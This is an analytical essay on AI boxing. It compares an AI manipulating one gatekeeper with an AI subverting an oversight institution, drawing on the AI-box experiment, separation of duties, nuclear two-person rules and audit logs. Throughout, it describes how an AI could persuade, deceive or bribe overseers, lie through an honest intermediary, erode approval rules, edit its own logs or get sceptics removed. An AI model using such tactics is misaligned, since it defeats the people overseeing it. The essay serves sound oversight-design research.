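# Manipulating one gatekeeper versus subverting an oversight institution

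## The lone guard and the oversight institution

An AI box confines an AI to a narrow channel of communication with people, usually text, so that it can affect the world only through what those people do after reading its words. AI safety researchers have discussed boxes since at least the early 2000s as a way to get useful work out of a system whose goals nobody can verify. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* sketches what a strict box might look like, with a sealed cage, no moving parts within the AI's reach, and perhaps a channel so thin that the AI can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". These physical barriers don't protect the person who reads the answers, and an AI that can persuade, trick or bribe that person does not need to break through them.

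Many accounts of an AI manipulating its overseers involve a single guard. A company or government running the AI could instead divide decisions among many staff, with rules about who may approve what and records that someone else checks. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters, partly because they disagree about how capable a future AI might be and partly because they use the same words for different arrangements. A worked example helps with the second problem by specifying the arrangement.

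### One request, two arrangements

Suppose a company runs a model on an isolated network to help engineers look for faults in software. The model then writes that it cannot finish a task without open internet access.

In the first version of the story, one employee reads the message and decides whether to switch the connection on. That employee is a gatekeeper, someone who alone can release the AI or widen its access. The clearest example is in the rules that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published in 2002 for the AI-box experiment, a role-play of this confrontation. His gatekeeper has sole power over release and may not send the AI to convince a committee, even a simulated one. Armstrong thought developers could do better than to "pick the least corruptible gatekeeper we can find, and hope for the best". But the further controls he describes act on the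 AI, by limiting what it can reach, shaping what it wants, or testing its answers for signs of danger, and they change little on the human side.

In the second version, the engineer who works with the model cannot open the connection herself. She files the model's request in writing, with the reason for it. Three approvers read it, one each from the security team, the network team and safety research, and the connection opens only if all three consent. An auditor who never talks to the model reads the log.

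These people are part of an oversight institution, which is one or more organizations whose staff, rules and records together determine what an AI may do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar definition of human oversight. It describes oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organization assigns people to it and trains them, and often distributed across individuals, levels of a hierarchy and separate organizations. It distinguishes at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct or stop individual outputs, systemic overseers monitor aggregate behaviour and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts. The engineer in the example is closest to the first layer and the auditor to the last.

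Separation of duties keeps the engineer from approving her own request. It means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve or conceal it. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example that the person who authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. An organization can enforce this by making two roles permanently incompatible, so that no engineer is ever an approver, or by checking at the moment of action, so that an engineer may approve a colleague's request but never her own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy AI agents, extends the principle to AI, stating that no single actor, human or AI, should both initiate and approve a consequential action.

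The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces a related US federal security control, under which organizations should keep the staff who administer access separate from the staff who administer audit. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Two employees who want to get round a divided procedure must ordinarily find each other, agree, and trust each other to keep quiet. An AI that misled both of them separately would get the effect of collusion without any agreement between them, and neither would know they had anything to confess.

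Multi-party approval is a rule that an action needs the consent of two or more people. Under NIST's corresponding term, *dual authorization*, each authorized person must also be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task. Three signatures from people who cannot judge the request do not meet this condition. In Gaube and colleagues' more detailed account, an overseer must have access to the relevant information, notice the important part, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and means to act. Even a sharp approver may lack the relevant information if he sees only the engineer's one-page summary. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers, specifying who was responsible for what revealed a risk that responsibility would become diffused between the two.

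A log is a record of what was said and done that others can check later, and some logs allow more checking than others. NIST defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including who accessed what, and an *audit trail* as a record detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of events surrounding an operation from start to result. In the example, an audit log would show that the connection opened at ten past two after three consents. With an audit trail, the auditor could work back from there to the first time the model brought up the internet, and see whether the engineer's request matched what the model had told her.

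If the auditor reads the log on Friday and the connection opened on Tuesday, she can limit the damage or expose the deception, but it is too late to refuse the request. Although she never talks to the model, she still reads its words if the log contains the conversation. She can't answer them, so the model can't adjust its case to her replies.

The last basic term is the alarm, a report of attempted manipulation that leads the institution to stop or investigate the AI. Gaube and colleagues write that, ordinarily, an overseer who finds a risk she lacks the power to fix reports it to another layer of oversight. In 2002, Yudkowsky included a version of the alarm among the variants of his experiment that he left for others to try. In this variant, each of several gatekeepers is physically able to free the AI, but they are permitted to do so only when they act together. The AI may speak secretly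 with any gatekeeper, who may then report the conversation to the others, truthfully or falsely.

The unanimity requirement in that variant works only if the box can't be opened without every member's approval. If every member can physically open it alone, the AI needs to win over only one of them. The same applies to the company's three approvers. If the engineer has an administrator's password that opens the connection, she is in effect the gatekeeper from the first version of the story, whatever the organization chart shows.

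### Persuasion, deception and inducement

Armstrong uses "social engineering" for nearly everything a boxed AI might do to the people around it, and other writers use "manipulation" just as broadly. This broad sense is often good enough, but it covers three different ways of influencing a person, which work differently when more than one person is involved.

Persuasion uses argument to change what someone wants or believes. The model tells the engineer that the faults it is looking for are already public, that every day of delay leaves customers exposed, and that a connected model would find the answer within the hour. All of this may be true. Deception causes a false belief. For example, the model reports that the task is impossible offline when it has already found a way to do it. Inducement uses threats or rewards and doesn't need to change the target's view of the facts. The model might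 offer the engineer a finished project to put her name on, or hint that it will reveal a mistake she made.

Researchers draw these distinctions somewhat differently, mainly because they want to know which kinds of influence are wrong. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and relies on evidence that survives the target's scrutiny, from manipulation, which undermines the target's reasoning. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation, and coercion, the forced narrowing of someone's options, as a separate category. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds exploitation to the list and reports that philosophers have not settled whether deception is a kind of manipulation or the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most theories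 define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each definition has trouble with some cases. Guilt trips and nagging, for instance, are hardly hidden from their targets.

For oversight, the moral ranking of these influences matters less than how each one reaches its target. Deception can be passed on in writing. If the engineer believes that the task is impossible offline, she will sincerely write so, and three approvers who have never exchanged a word with the model will read a false statement from an honest colleague. Persuasion is harder to pass on, because the approvers get the model's case in the engineer's words, without the back-and-forth that may have won her over. The forum post *the ai box box* proposes to exploit this with an arrangement in which the person who talks to the AI has no power to release it and afterwards makes only a brief statement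 to a gatekeeping committee. Inducement usually needs a private channel to its target, and a full log removes much of that privacy.

Real attempts would mix the three. A false argument is both persuasion and deception. Charm and guilt are closer to inducement when the target gives in to get rid of the feeling, and closer to persuasion when the feeling changes what she thinks is right. Some overlap is acceptable because the categories are meant to help work out which safeguards could catch which attempts.

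An AI can change an oversight institution's decision without subverting it. Suppose a model makes a sound argument for internet access, and the approvers check it and agree. Nothing has gone wrong, even though an AI changed their minds. An institution that could never be persuaded this way would be safe but useless. Subversion is better understood as getting a decision that the institution's staff would have refused, under their own rules, had they known the facts and been free of threats and bribes. It is harder to classify a case where the model persuades the staff to want different rules without using falsehoods or bribes.

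### Less than release

In Yudkowsky's experiment, the gatekeeper either chose to let the AI out or did not. Under his rules, granting the AI a limited, input-only internet connection did not count as letting it out, even where a real AI could obviously have used the connection to escape. That rule was sensible for testing whether a mind can be changed through a text terminal, but it would miss most of the ways an oversight institution can fail.

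In the example, the model may gain a great deal without ever being granted open access. The company might decide that renewals of small, temporary permissions need one approver instead of three because the model's earlier requests were reasonable. That weaker check would then apply to every later request. Or the auditor might report an odd passage in the log, and a manager who has heard a plausible explanation from the model might file the report as a false positive. The written rules would stay the same, but the auditor would learn not to bother next time. Or all three approvers might follow the procedure correctly but consent on false grounds, because the request misdescribes the connection as a narrow one for downloading documentation.

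None of these looks like an escape, and the AI remains formally contained in each case. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a better test than formal containment. They also warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. An AI can also fool a lone gatekeeper in small ways, but an institution has many more parts that an AI could weaken one at a time, and each staff member may see only one of them.

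### Two questions that look like one

People who argue about boxed AI often ask whether a sufficiently clever AI could manipulate its overseers. This could mean two things. The first is whether, for each overseer, there is some conversation that would move them. The second is whether the AI has some course of action that would lead the institution to the decision the AI wants before anyone raises an effective alarm.

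An AI that can manipulate one gatekeeper cannot necessarily subvert an oversight institution. Even if each of the three approvers has a weak point, the AI must still reach all three through an engineer and a form, and whatever sways the security officer may lead the safety researcher to raise an alarm. The AI needs a single course of action that works on everyone whose consent or silence it requires, which is a stronger condition than having a different one that would work on each person alone.

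Strong individuals also don't guarantee a sound decision. The approvers might be impossible to bribe and very hard to argue with, but the model may not have to try either if it can mislead the engineer, whose honest request then persuades them. Deceiving one person is enough here to change a decision made by five. The answer to the second question depends on how the institution is organized as much as on its people: who relies on whose information, whose consent is required, who can stop the process, and whether anyone listens to them.

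*Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that institutions are reliable because of their structure, such as separated duties and adversarial review, rather than because they perfect their members' character. Many students of organizations would accept this. The paper tests the idea on teams of AI agents that completed 474 small writing and curation projects. The results are some evidence that structure can make up for unreliable members, but not evidence about human staff facing an AI that is trying to mislead them. A structure that corrects honest mistakes may do much worse against mistakes that an adversary has chosen.

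There are three main views on how much protection an institution adds over a lone guard. The first is that a sufficiently capable AI can persuade people however many of them stand guard, so extra overseers add little. The second is that an institution is a far harder target, because the AI must win over or deceive several people without setting off an alarm. The third is that institutions have weaknesses that a lone guard does not have, such as approvers who check less carefully because others are also checking. The second and third views can both be true, either of different institutions or of one institution under different kinds of attack.

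## The view that people can be talked round however many stand guard

The argument that extra guards add little starts from the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI could persuade the people guarding it. Yudkowsky made this claim in a short dialogue that opens his 2002 page on the AI-box experiment. One speaker suggests keeping a new AI in sealed hardware, with a single line to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that this might hold an AI less clever than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one well above human intelligence, would convince the programmers to let it out. The second speaker adds that no amount of security on the box would help, because "Humans are not secure". When the first speaker protests that he can always say no, the second answers that the AI would make him want to say yes.

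In computer security, a system is insecure if some input makes it do what its owner has forbidden. The dialogue applies the same idea to people. At least one of the conversations a programmer could have ends with the box open, and a mind that thinks faster and better than the programmer can probably find it. Yudkowsky defends this in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, against people who can't imagine any words that would change their minds. He writes that when someone can't think of an argument that would convince them, their brain has only searched for one and not found it yet. That is a fair reply to overconfidence, and it applies to a committee too, since ten people who each fail to imagine being persuaded have run ten failed searches. But it doesn't show that a convincing argument exists, and for some people and decisions there may be none, at least within the length of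 a conversation.

### The AI-box experiment

The dialogue ends with the second speaker proposing a test, which Yudkowsky ran. Two people meet in a private chat channel for at least two hours. One plays the AI and argues for release, while the other plays the gatekeeper, who may resolve beforehand to believe anything, as firmly as they like. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20, and both gatekeepers let him out.

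People then began to offer him thousands of dollars to play. *Shut up and do the impossible!* gives the example of someone promising to pay $5,000 if he could talk them into releasing him. A gatekeeper who gave in would now lose money, where before they would only have failed to win it. He checked that his opponents could afford the loss and played three times. He won the first game, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

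Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* sums up the series as three successes in five attempts, against a $10 reward. The count is right, but Yudkowsky won both games with low stakes and only one of the three with higher stakes. The gatekeeper who lost that game later wrote on the forum LessWrong that they had been indifferent to the money and curious about the methods, and that they doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. The results fit that suspicion, but five games are far too few to settle it.

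Yudkowsky wrote the detailed protocol only after the second game. The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum, although he says he voluntarily followed the later rules for the AI player. Under those rules, the AI player may promise the gatekeeper anything within the story but can't offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI.

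The gatekeeper may be illogical, drop out of character, or refuse to be convinced, but may not leave early or arrange for the AI's hardware to be destroyed as soon as the AI argues for its freedom. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code or tests its cure for cancer, the AI player decides the result. The gatekeeper can't consult real friends, but can make up advice from imaginary ones and have the AI respond to it.

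These rules and the ban on committees take away delay, independent testing, a colleague's opinion and the power to end the conversation, which are most of the protections an oversight institution has. Yudkowsky chose the rules because he wanted to test the "very strong claim" that a transhuman AI can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, and a gatekeeper who leaves the room isn't testing it. But the same rules make the game a poor model of the software company's three approvers, who could ask for a second opinion on the model's request and go home for the weekend.

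He did list committee versions among the variants he left for others to try. In one, the AI must convince every member of a committee of gatekeepers, or a majority of them. In another, a single player simulates the whole committee. Nobody seems to have published the result of either in the 24 years since. *the ai box box* lists isolation among the flaws in a lone gatekeeper's position and proposes a committee game to remedy it. The design includes impairing the players' memories of the session, but the paper reports no result from playing it.

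*i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes what may be the closest thing to a committee game that anyone has played, though it was a single game in which one person pretended to be an organization. The AI player reports losing "tons of time" to details such as the design of some nanobots, which the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers verified. The bureaucracy worked in the sense that the gatekeeper never let the AI out, but the engineers approved the nanobots, which the player points out would have been akin to release in real life.

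Yudkowsky also described a harder version in a LessWrong comment. The gatekeeper can end the game at any moment by typing that the AI is destroyed, but the AI player gets to say one sentence first. He had not played this version, but thought he had a decent chance of winning if the stakes were huge and his opponent believed they could hold a superhuman AI. A reader argued that there must be some message length below which superintelligence stops helping, since no single character could convince anyone of much. The reply matters for an institution because a distant approver may see only a few lines that the AI wrote.

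### What the games can show

The games refute the first speaker's claim in the dialogue that there was no chance words on a screen would make him open the box. At least two people who were about as sure as he was have opened it for a human playing the AI. Supporters of the view argue that if a human with a couple of hours and nothing real to offer sometimes succeeds, a superintelligent AI with months to prepare and real gifts to offer should do much better. This is a strong argument about a single gatekeeper.

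The games can't be used to estimate a success rate. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and his policy at the time was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Other players have mostly done worse. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports winning one game as the gatekeeper and another as the AI, but still thinks gatekeepers should win by default and calls the exceptions a statistical anomaly. Many games had been played, but Tuxedage knew of hardly any that anyone besides Yudkowsky and Tuxedage had won as the AI.

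By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had won three games and lost three. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* states that the AI "seems to win about half the time", which is close to these two players' combined record of six wins in eleven games. That rate is probably much too high for everyone who has tried. The AI player does still win sometimes, as in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, but nobody has counted all the games, and people are more likely to write a forum post about a win than about a loss. Controlled experiments on AI persuasion are a better source for rates.

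The losing gatekeepers were also not much like professional guards. Tuxedage's defeated opponent, who goes by SoundLogic, explained before the game that being unable to imagine the winning arguments felt like a glaring hole in their knowledge. The person who lost Yudkowsky's expensive game was curious too. An organization could choose staff who lack this curiosity, and they would know that the AI was real. A gatekeeper in a game knows that typing the words releases nothing, and one who worries about AI may be half willing to lose in order to warn others. These differences make the game easier for the AI player than real life would be for an equally skilled AI, though the ban on real rewards makes it harder.

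SoundLogic's later comments are perhaps the most useful evidence about institutions from any of these games. When a reader asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the decision to release the AI, SoundLogic was unsure at first. After more thought, SoundLogic said no and suggested that the game had induced a "let the AI out of the box phase", which had lasted quite a while. If other people recover in the same way, a rule requiring a delay and a second confirmation before release might keep an AI confined even after it has won someone over. Yudkowsky's protocol can't detect such a recovery, because it lets the AI player skip the week in which the phase might pass.

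The players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky defends this secrecy by arguing that spectators who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have been convinced by *that*, and so wouldn't believe it could happen to them. His worry is sensible, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the winning words would have worked on a second gatekeeper, which bears on whether a group could be persuaded.

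*Shut up and do the impossible!* says only that there was no super-clever trick and that Yudkowsky "just did it the hard way". Tuxedage, who gives a little more detail, doubts that an easy, universal trigger for controlling people exists, and looks instead for the difficult one that fits the particular opponent. This is also one reason for the advice never to play against a friend, who knows too much about you. A player using this approach would have to start again with each new guard.

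### From one guard to many

Tuxedage had lost an earlier game as the AI in January 2013, and readers of that account argued about how much extra guards would help. One commenter said that security-minded people wouldn't consider a lone gatekeeper competent. The commenter argued that anyone who thinks an AI is dangerous and persuasive should at least have several people present and require a significant number of them to agree, because a group of mutually suspicious people is much harder to convince than one person. Another commenter replied that this was "making a five-inch fence half an inch higher". On this view, a sufficiently advanced agent would see a person as a causal system made of brain regions, and a group as just a larger system of the same kind.

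The defender of groups answered that "half an inch" was off by multiple orders of magnitude. When a third reader asked for evidence and suggested ways in which a group might be *easier* to sway, the defender appealed to real-world practice without naming a case. Organizations vet people before trusting them, and a vital part of the policy is to relieve anyone who shows signs of being persuaded. Locks, guards or cryptography can enforce the required number of people, and some of the cryptographic methods are provably secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power. With these methods, the AI can't calculate a missing key, however clever it is, but they don't stop it from persuading the person who holds one.

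The two commenters agreed about more than their tone suggests. The defender of groups conceded that the AI the other had in mind would be dangerously likely to escape even a competent box, and that using any of its advice would be extremely dangerous. They disagreed mainly about how much protection a group adds against a somewhat weaker AI.

Simple arithmetic shows how both could be right. Suppose an AI must persuade all ten guards, approaches each one separately, and has the same chance with each regardless of how the other attempts went. If it succeeds with 999 people in a thousand, the ten guards stop it only about once in a hundred tries, and half an inch of fence is a good description. If it succeeds with one person in two, it gets past all ten about once in a thousand tries, and "orders of magnitude" is literally correct. An AI that could win over nine people in ten would be a far better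 persuader than anyone who has played the box game, yet the ten guards would still stop it about two times in three. The fence argument therefore holds only if the AI almost never fails with anybody, which is a much stronger premise than superhuman persuasion. The case for groups requires only that the AI sometimes fails and that the guards don't all fail for the same reason.

The remark about causal systems doesn't establish the stronger premise. Knowing that a group of people is made of brains doesn't show how hard the group is to manipulate, just as a robber learns very little about how hard a bank is to rob from knowing that it is made of people, paper and steel. Even an AI that understood each guard perfectly would still have to get the right words to them. If an approver reads only two sentences on a form, the limit on short messages still applies, however well the AI understands brains.

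Armstrong gives the view better support in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, where he asks the reader to think of the AI as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. Developers could train copies of an AI in different skills, choose copies at moments when they are doing especially well in group interactions, and network them. He argues that no human group could out-think such a committee, because human organizations have trouble sharing information quickly and working well together. This answers the objection that the AI must start again with each guard, since it can presumably assign a copy to every guard the operators add.

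Armstrong also describes an appeal that might not need to be tailored to each guard. The AI could offer a world free of poverty, hunger, war, disease or death, and he warns that genuine altruism is no defence against this. If the offer persuades one conscientious guard, it may well persuade ten, and an organization that recruits for conscientiousness would be selecting people who share the weakness. Or the AI might become so important to the economy that people dare not turn it off whatever it does, in which case the number of guards would hardly matter.

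These arguments apply to groups, but they assume a superintelligence, which the commenters already agreed would probably get out. Armstrong says that such an AI would exploit "rivalries, institutional weaknesses and ethical dilemmas" better than any human could, which acknowledges that there may be more than one guard. But the only independent checkers he describes in detail are machines. He suggests putting the same question to several slightly different AIs that can't communicate with each other, so that a lie would work only if they all happened to tell the same one. Human approvers who hear an AI's case separately get only part of this benefit, because a single AI can tell them all the same lie.

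In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a longer paper on confined AIs with Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, made almost the same claim as the 2002 dialogue. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* quotes him as writing that human beings "are not secure systems," especially against a superintelligent schemer and persuader. The sentence covers any number of gatekeepers because it is about human beings in general, but it contains no separate argument about what changes when they work together.

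Bostrom's practical advice is milder than the slogan. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reports that he thinks limiting what an AI can do could be useful in the initial stages of development, although he doesn't expect the limits to hold a superintelligence even for a short time. To control one, he would shape its goals. According to a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he holds that developers must put either kind of control in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

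There may be a period, of unknown length, when AIs can persuade some people but not others, and nobody can be sure beforehand who will give way. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Bostrom say about superintelligence and still want more than one guard during that period.

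## The view that an institution is a far harder target

People who think an oversight institution is a far harder target than a lone gatekeeper mostly argue from the experience of banks, armies and accountants. Long before anyone worried about AI, these groups wanted more than one guard, usually to protect against dishonest or careless employees. They learned to build procedures that could work even when they couldn't vouch for everyone involved.

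### Keys, clerks and missile crews

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for protecting data. One is separation of privilege, the principle that a lock that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock that needs one. Once the lock is shut, its owner can keep the keys in different places and make different people, programs or organizations responsible for them, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. They credit Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers, and give the bank safe-deposit box as an example.

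For AI oversight, the important word in that list is "deception". Someone who tricks one key holder still has to deal with the other, unless the second relies on the first one's word. At the software company in the earlier example, all three approvers read the engineer's form, so a single lie to her can win all three approvals. Another of the eight principles is that designers should minimize any mechanism that many users share and depend on, because it may carry information between them in unintended ways. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of things like shared program variables, but a one-page summary that every approver relies on has a similar drawback.

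They also explain why the added difficulty is hard to estimate. Analysts of physical security compare the resources needed to get round a barrier with those the attacker has. The 456,976 possible four-letter passwords give good protection against someone typing guesses by hand but almost none against a machine that tries a million a second. Supporters of the first view could make the same argument about human guards facing a superintelligence. But attackers often defeat a protection indirectly, by waiting for a failure or searching for a design mistake, and then nobody can reliably estimate the resources needed.

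Much of that early work concerned who may read or change a file. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error in their records than about secrecy, and that they had developed good controls of their own. In response, computing societies and US government bodies sponsored a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

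Clark and Wilson describe two controls. The first lets staff change the books only through fixed procedures that keep them consistent, such as double-entry bookkeeping. The second is separation of duty, which they illustrate with a purchase. One person authorizes the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorizes payment, which should happen only if the other three steps have been completed. A clerk who did all four jobs could pay a fictitious company for goods that never came, and the books would still balance.

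The fraud fails because the person who records deliveries has to look at the loading dock. Four signatures on the same sheet of paper would not stop it. To get the same benefit, the software company would need one approver to test whether the task is impossible offline and another to check what the connection would let the model reach. If all three approvers just read the form, they are only checking that it is internally consistent.

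Clark and Wilson accept that separation of duty fails if the clerks collude, but say it has worked very well against fraud in practice. They suggest picking the people for an operation at random, so that two would-be conspirators work together only by chance.

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is stricter than either of these. According to the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the rule's purpose was to "make sure" that a lone individual could not perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure on a nuclear weapon. The later US Air Force (2020) rules aim only to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts.

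At least two authorized people must be present wherever the rule applies. Each must hold a certificate of personal reliability, have completed the training, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Two people with only interim certificates can't form a team, and an entrance guard doesn't count as the partner of someone inside. Each member must immediately act to stop an incorrect procedure and then report it. Staff must also report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if no tampering occurred.

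The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) also require both members of a missile crew to authenticate an order before they start to carry it out, and prohibit any individual or courier team from having simultaneous access to all the codes needed for a launch. *Two-man rule*, from President and the Bomb, adds that one person can't reach both launch keys quickly enough to turn them.

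Two officers who agree are not supposed to be enough to launch a missile. In normal operation, at least two launch control centres must be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. A launch command from a single centre starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, to give the others time to notice and stop it. One crew member may sleep on duty, but both must be awake when the container of authentication codes is unlocked or when any visitor other than certain commanders is in the room.

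These rules are good evidence that organizations with a lot to lose don't rely on one trustworthy person. They are weaker evidence about AI, because they mainly guard against a lone insider who goes wrong. Two honest officers who receive a properly authenticated order will carry it out together, and the two-person rule doesn't help them detect whether someone deceived the sender.

### What the extra people do

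The simplest effect of adding people is that the AI needs more of them to agree. In the box game, the AI player wins as soon as one person gives in. With three approvers, winning over the security officer is not enough, and the AI has to keep him on its side while the other two decide. How much protection this adds depends on how likely each person is to give in and whether they tend to give in together.

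Approvers can also differ in what they know and what they want. An engineer who wants her task finished may be swayed by an argument about lost time. The same argument should work less well on a security officer who will take the blame for a breach. A network specialist can see that a connection described as narrow would reach much of the internet. An AI that needs approval from all three must make a request that appeals to the engineer, looks safe to the security officer and strikes the specialist as technically accurate. Perhaps they should approve a request that really has all three qualities.

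*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) gives a formal economic version of the argument for dividing supervision. It models self-interested regulators who monitor a firm and may do it favours in return for a share of the proceeds. The system's designer can prevent this by making honest reports pay better than the bribe. The paper shows that splitting the monitoring among several regulators can make such bargains easier to prevent, and so protect against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firm.

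In a simplified example with invented numbers, a regulator has found something that a firm wants to hide. Her silence is worth $10 million to the firm if its other secrets are safe, but only $4 million if a second regulator has already uncovered one of them. A single regulator who did all the monitoring would know whether the other secrets were safe, and could demand close to $10 million if they were. A regulator who does only half the monitoring doesn't know. If she wants to name a price that the firm is certain to accept, she can't ask for more than $4 million, and a reward slightly above that will get her to report what she found.

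The argument assumes that the regulator wants to be certain the firm will accept her offer. Laffont and Martimort find that their result holds under different firm preferences and orders of events, as long as corrupt offers are "safe", meaning that the firm accepts them whatever it is hiding. A regulator willing to gamble could ask for $10 million and sometimes get it. The regulators must also act separately, because two who pooled their files would be in the same position as one who did all the monitoring.

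Applied to AI, the model supports dividing oversight to defend against inducement. An auditor who sees only half the log can't tell how much her silence is worth to the AI, which makes it harder for her to strike a bargain. But the model assumes that she knows what she is concealing. A deceived auditor isn't concealing anything, and seeing only half the log makes it harder for her to catch a lie about the other half. The nuclear rules suggest a way to guard against both inducement and deception. No member of a maintenance team may know both combinations to a door with two locks, but everyone on the team must understand the task well enough to catch a colleague's mistake.

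Delay gives people time to stop finding an argument persuasive, as eventually happened to the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage's AI. Breaks during long conversations could also help, although a very capable AI might keep up the pressure across them, as some people do in arguments that last for days. Delay helps against deception only if someone uses the time to check. If nobody tries to do the task offline, a false claim that this is impossible will be just as convincing a week later.

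An AI could also try to avoid the delay by claiming an emergency. The US Air Force lets commanders deviate from many safety rules in an emergency, but never to fire a weapon without a valid order. A company could let its staff hurry almost anything except a decision to give the AI more access.

Some reviewers might never talk to the AI or be unknown to it, so it can't tailor its case to them. Its messages have to win over the person in the conversation without looking suspicious to a reviewer who reads them later, and flattery that pleases the first may alarm the second. But hiding the reviewers won't help much if a superintelligence has techniques that work on nearly everybody.

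Secrecy of this kind seems to conflict with another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance of its design, only on specific keys or passwords that are easier to guard. An arrangement that works only while the AI doesn't know there is a second reader would break this rule, and an AI that helps with the company's paperwork might well learn of the reader. Clark and Wilson's random selection largely avoids this problem. The AI can know that two people out of fifty will read every log, because the company needs to hide only this week's names and can draw new ones if they leak.

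A gatekeeper who works alone has no colleagues to notice if she changes. The US Air Force requires staff who work with nuclear weapons to report unreliable colleagues immediately, and to report any problems of their own that might affect their reliability. An AI company could likewise take anyone who starts arguing the model's case off duty, at least until someone else has read their conversation with it.

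Relieving people in this way is difficult because someone the AI has manipulated can look just like someone persuaded by a good argument. If the company removes everyone who agrees with the model, it will get little use out of the model, and staff will learn to hide their opinions. An AI might also get a sceptic removed by making her seem unreliable. Moving people to other work without blame would probably make staff less likely to hide their opinions, but it wouldn't stop an AI from getting sceptics removed.

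Finally, one refusal in an institution might end the conversation and start an investigation, whereas the AI player in a box game can try something else each time the gatekeeper says no. Missile crews who see signs of an unauthorized launch command must begin to block it immediately, without waiting for the other launch centres to agree. Stopping a launch therefore takes much less cooperation than starting one, which requires several people. An oversight institution can copy this asymmetry by letting any approver halt the process.

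The risk that someone will report it may deter an AI from trying at all unless it is confident about everyone it has to approach. But an approver can report only manipulation she recognizes, and a successful deception looks like an ordinary request. Logs help catch some of what she misses. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this kind of protection to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can get into but not without leaving damage. They warn that a clever attacker inside a computer can often repair the damage, so an auditor is much less likely to catch an AI that can edit its own log.

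### The prison analogy

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that if clever talk could get past any human gatekeeper, prisons would have trouble holding clever people. Its example is Yudkowsky, who has talked his way out of several pretend boxes. It is hard to believe that he could persuade a real prison guard to release him within a few hours. The post concludes that the people who played gatekeepers were the wrong people for the job, since they enjoy strange ideas and are unusually willing to change their minds. It suggests using prison guards or spies instead, because their employers may have trained or selected them to resist new arguments.

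One reader objected that most prisoners have only "puny sticks and carrots". A guard who lets someone go will almost certainly be blamed, so only a very large bribe or threat would persuade him, and a prisoner who would have to spend his life in hiding would struggle to offer either. Another reader answered that a person who releases an AI could also face arrest and public disgrace. The box game obscures this risk because the AI player can write a backstory in which nobody punishes the gatekeeper.

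The objection's point about rewards favours the first view, since an AI that can offer a cure or a fortune has much more to bargain with than any prisoner, and the record of prison guards is weak evidence of whether people would refuse such an offer. Its point about punishment, however, favours institutions. If guards refuse because they would be punished, rather than because they have unusually strong minds, then a company can get similar behaviour from ordinary staff by imposing similar consequences, which is much easier than finding people whom nobody can persuade.

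But punishment deters only people who know they are breaking a rule, so it doesn't protect against deception. It also works only if the guard expects the institution to be able to punish her afterwards, and she might not if the AI has convinced her that it will soon be in charge.

Guards' reluctance to open the gate also makes prisons look more resistant to manipulation than they are. In 2015, two men escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility in New York State with tools that a civilian supervisor in the prison's tailor shop had smuggled in. She had become close to the prisoners, and hid some of the tools in frozen meat. An officer who was friendly with one of the men took him the meat without having it searched, and later said he hadn't known what was inside. Neither employee had to unlock a gate, and the officer may not have known he was helping with an escape. Counting how often guards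 release prisoners would miss this kind of manipulation, just as counting how often gatekeepers release an AI would miss most of the smaller concessions that could help it.

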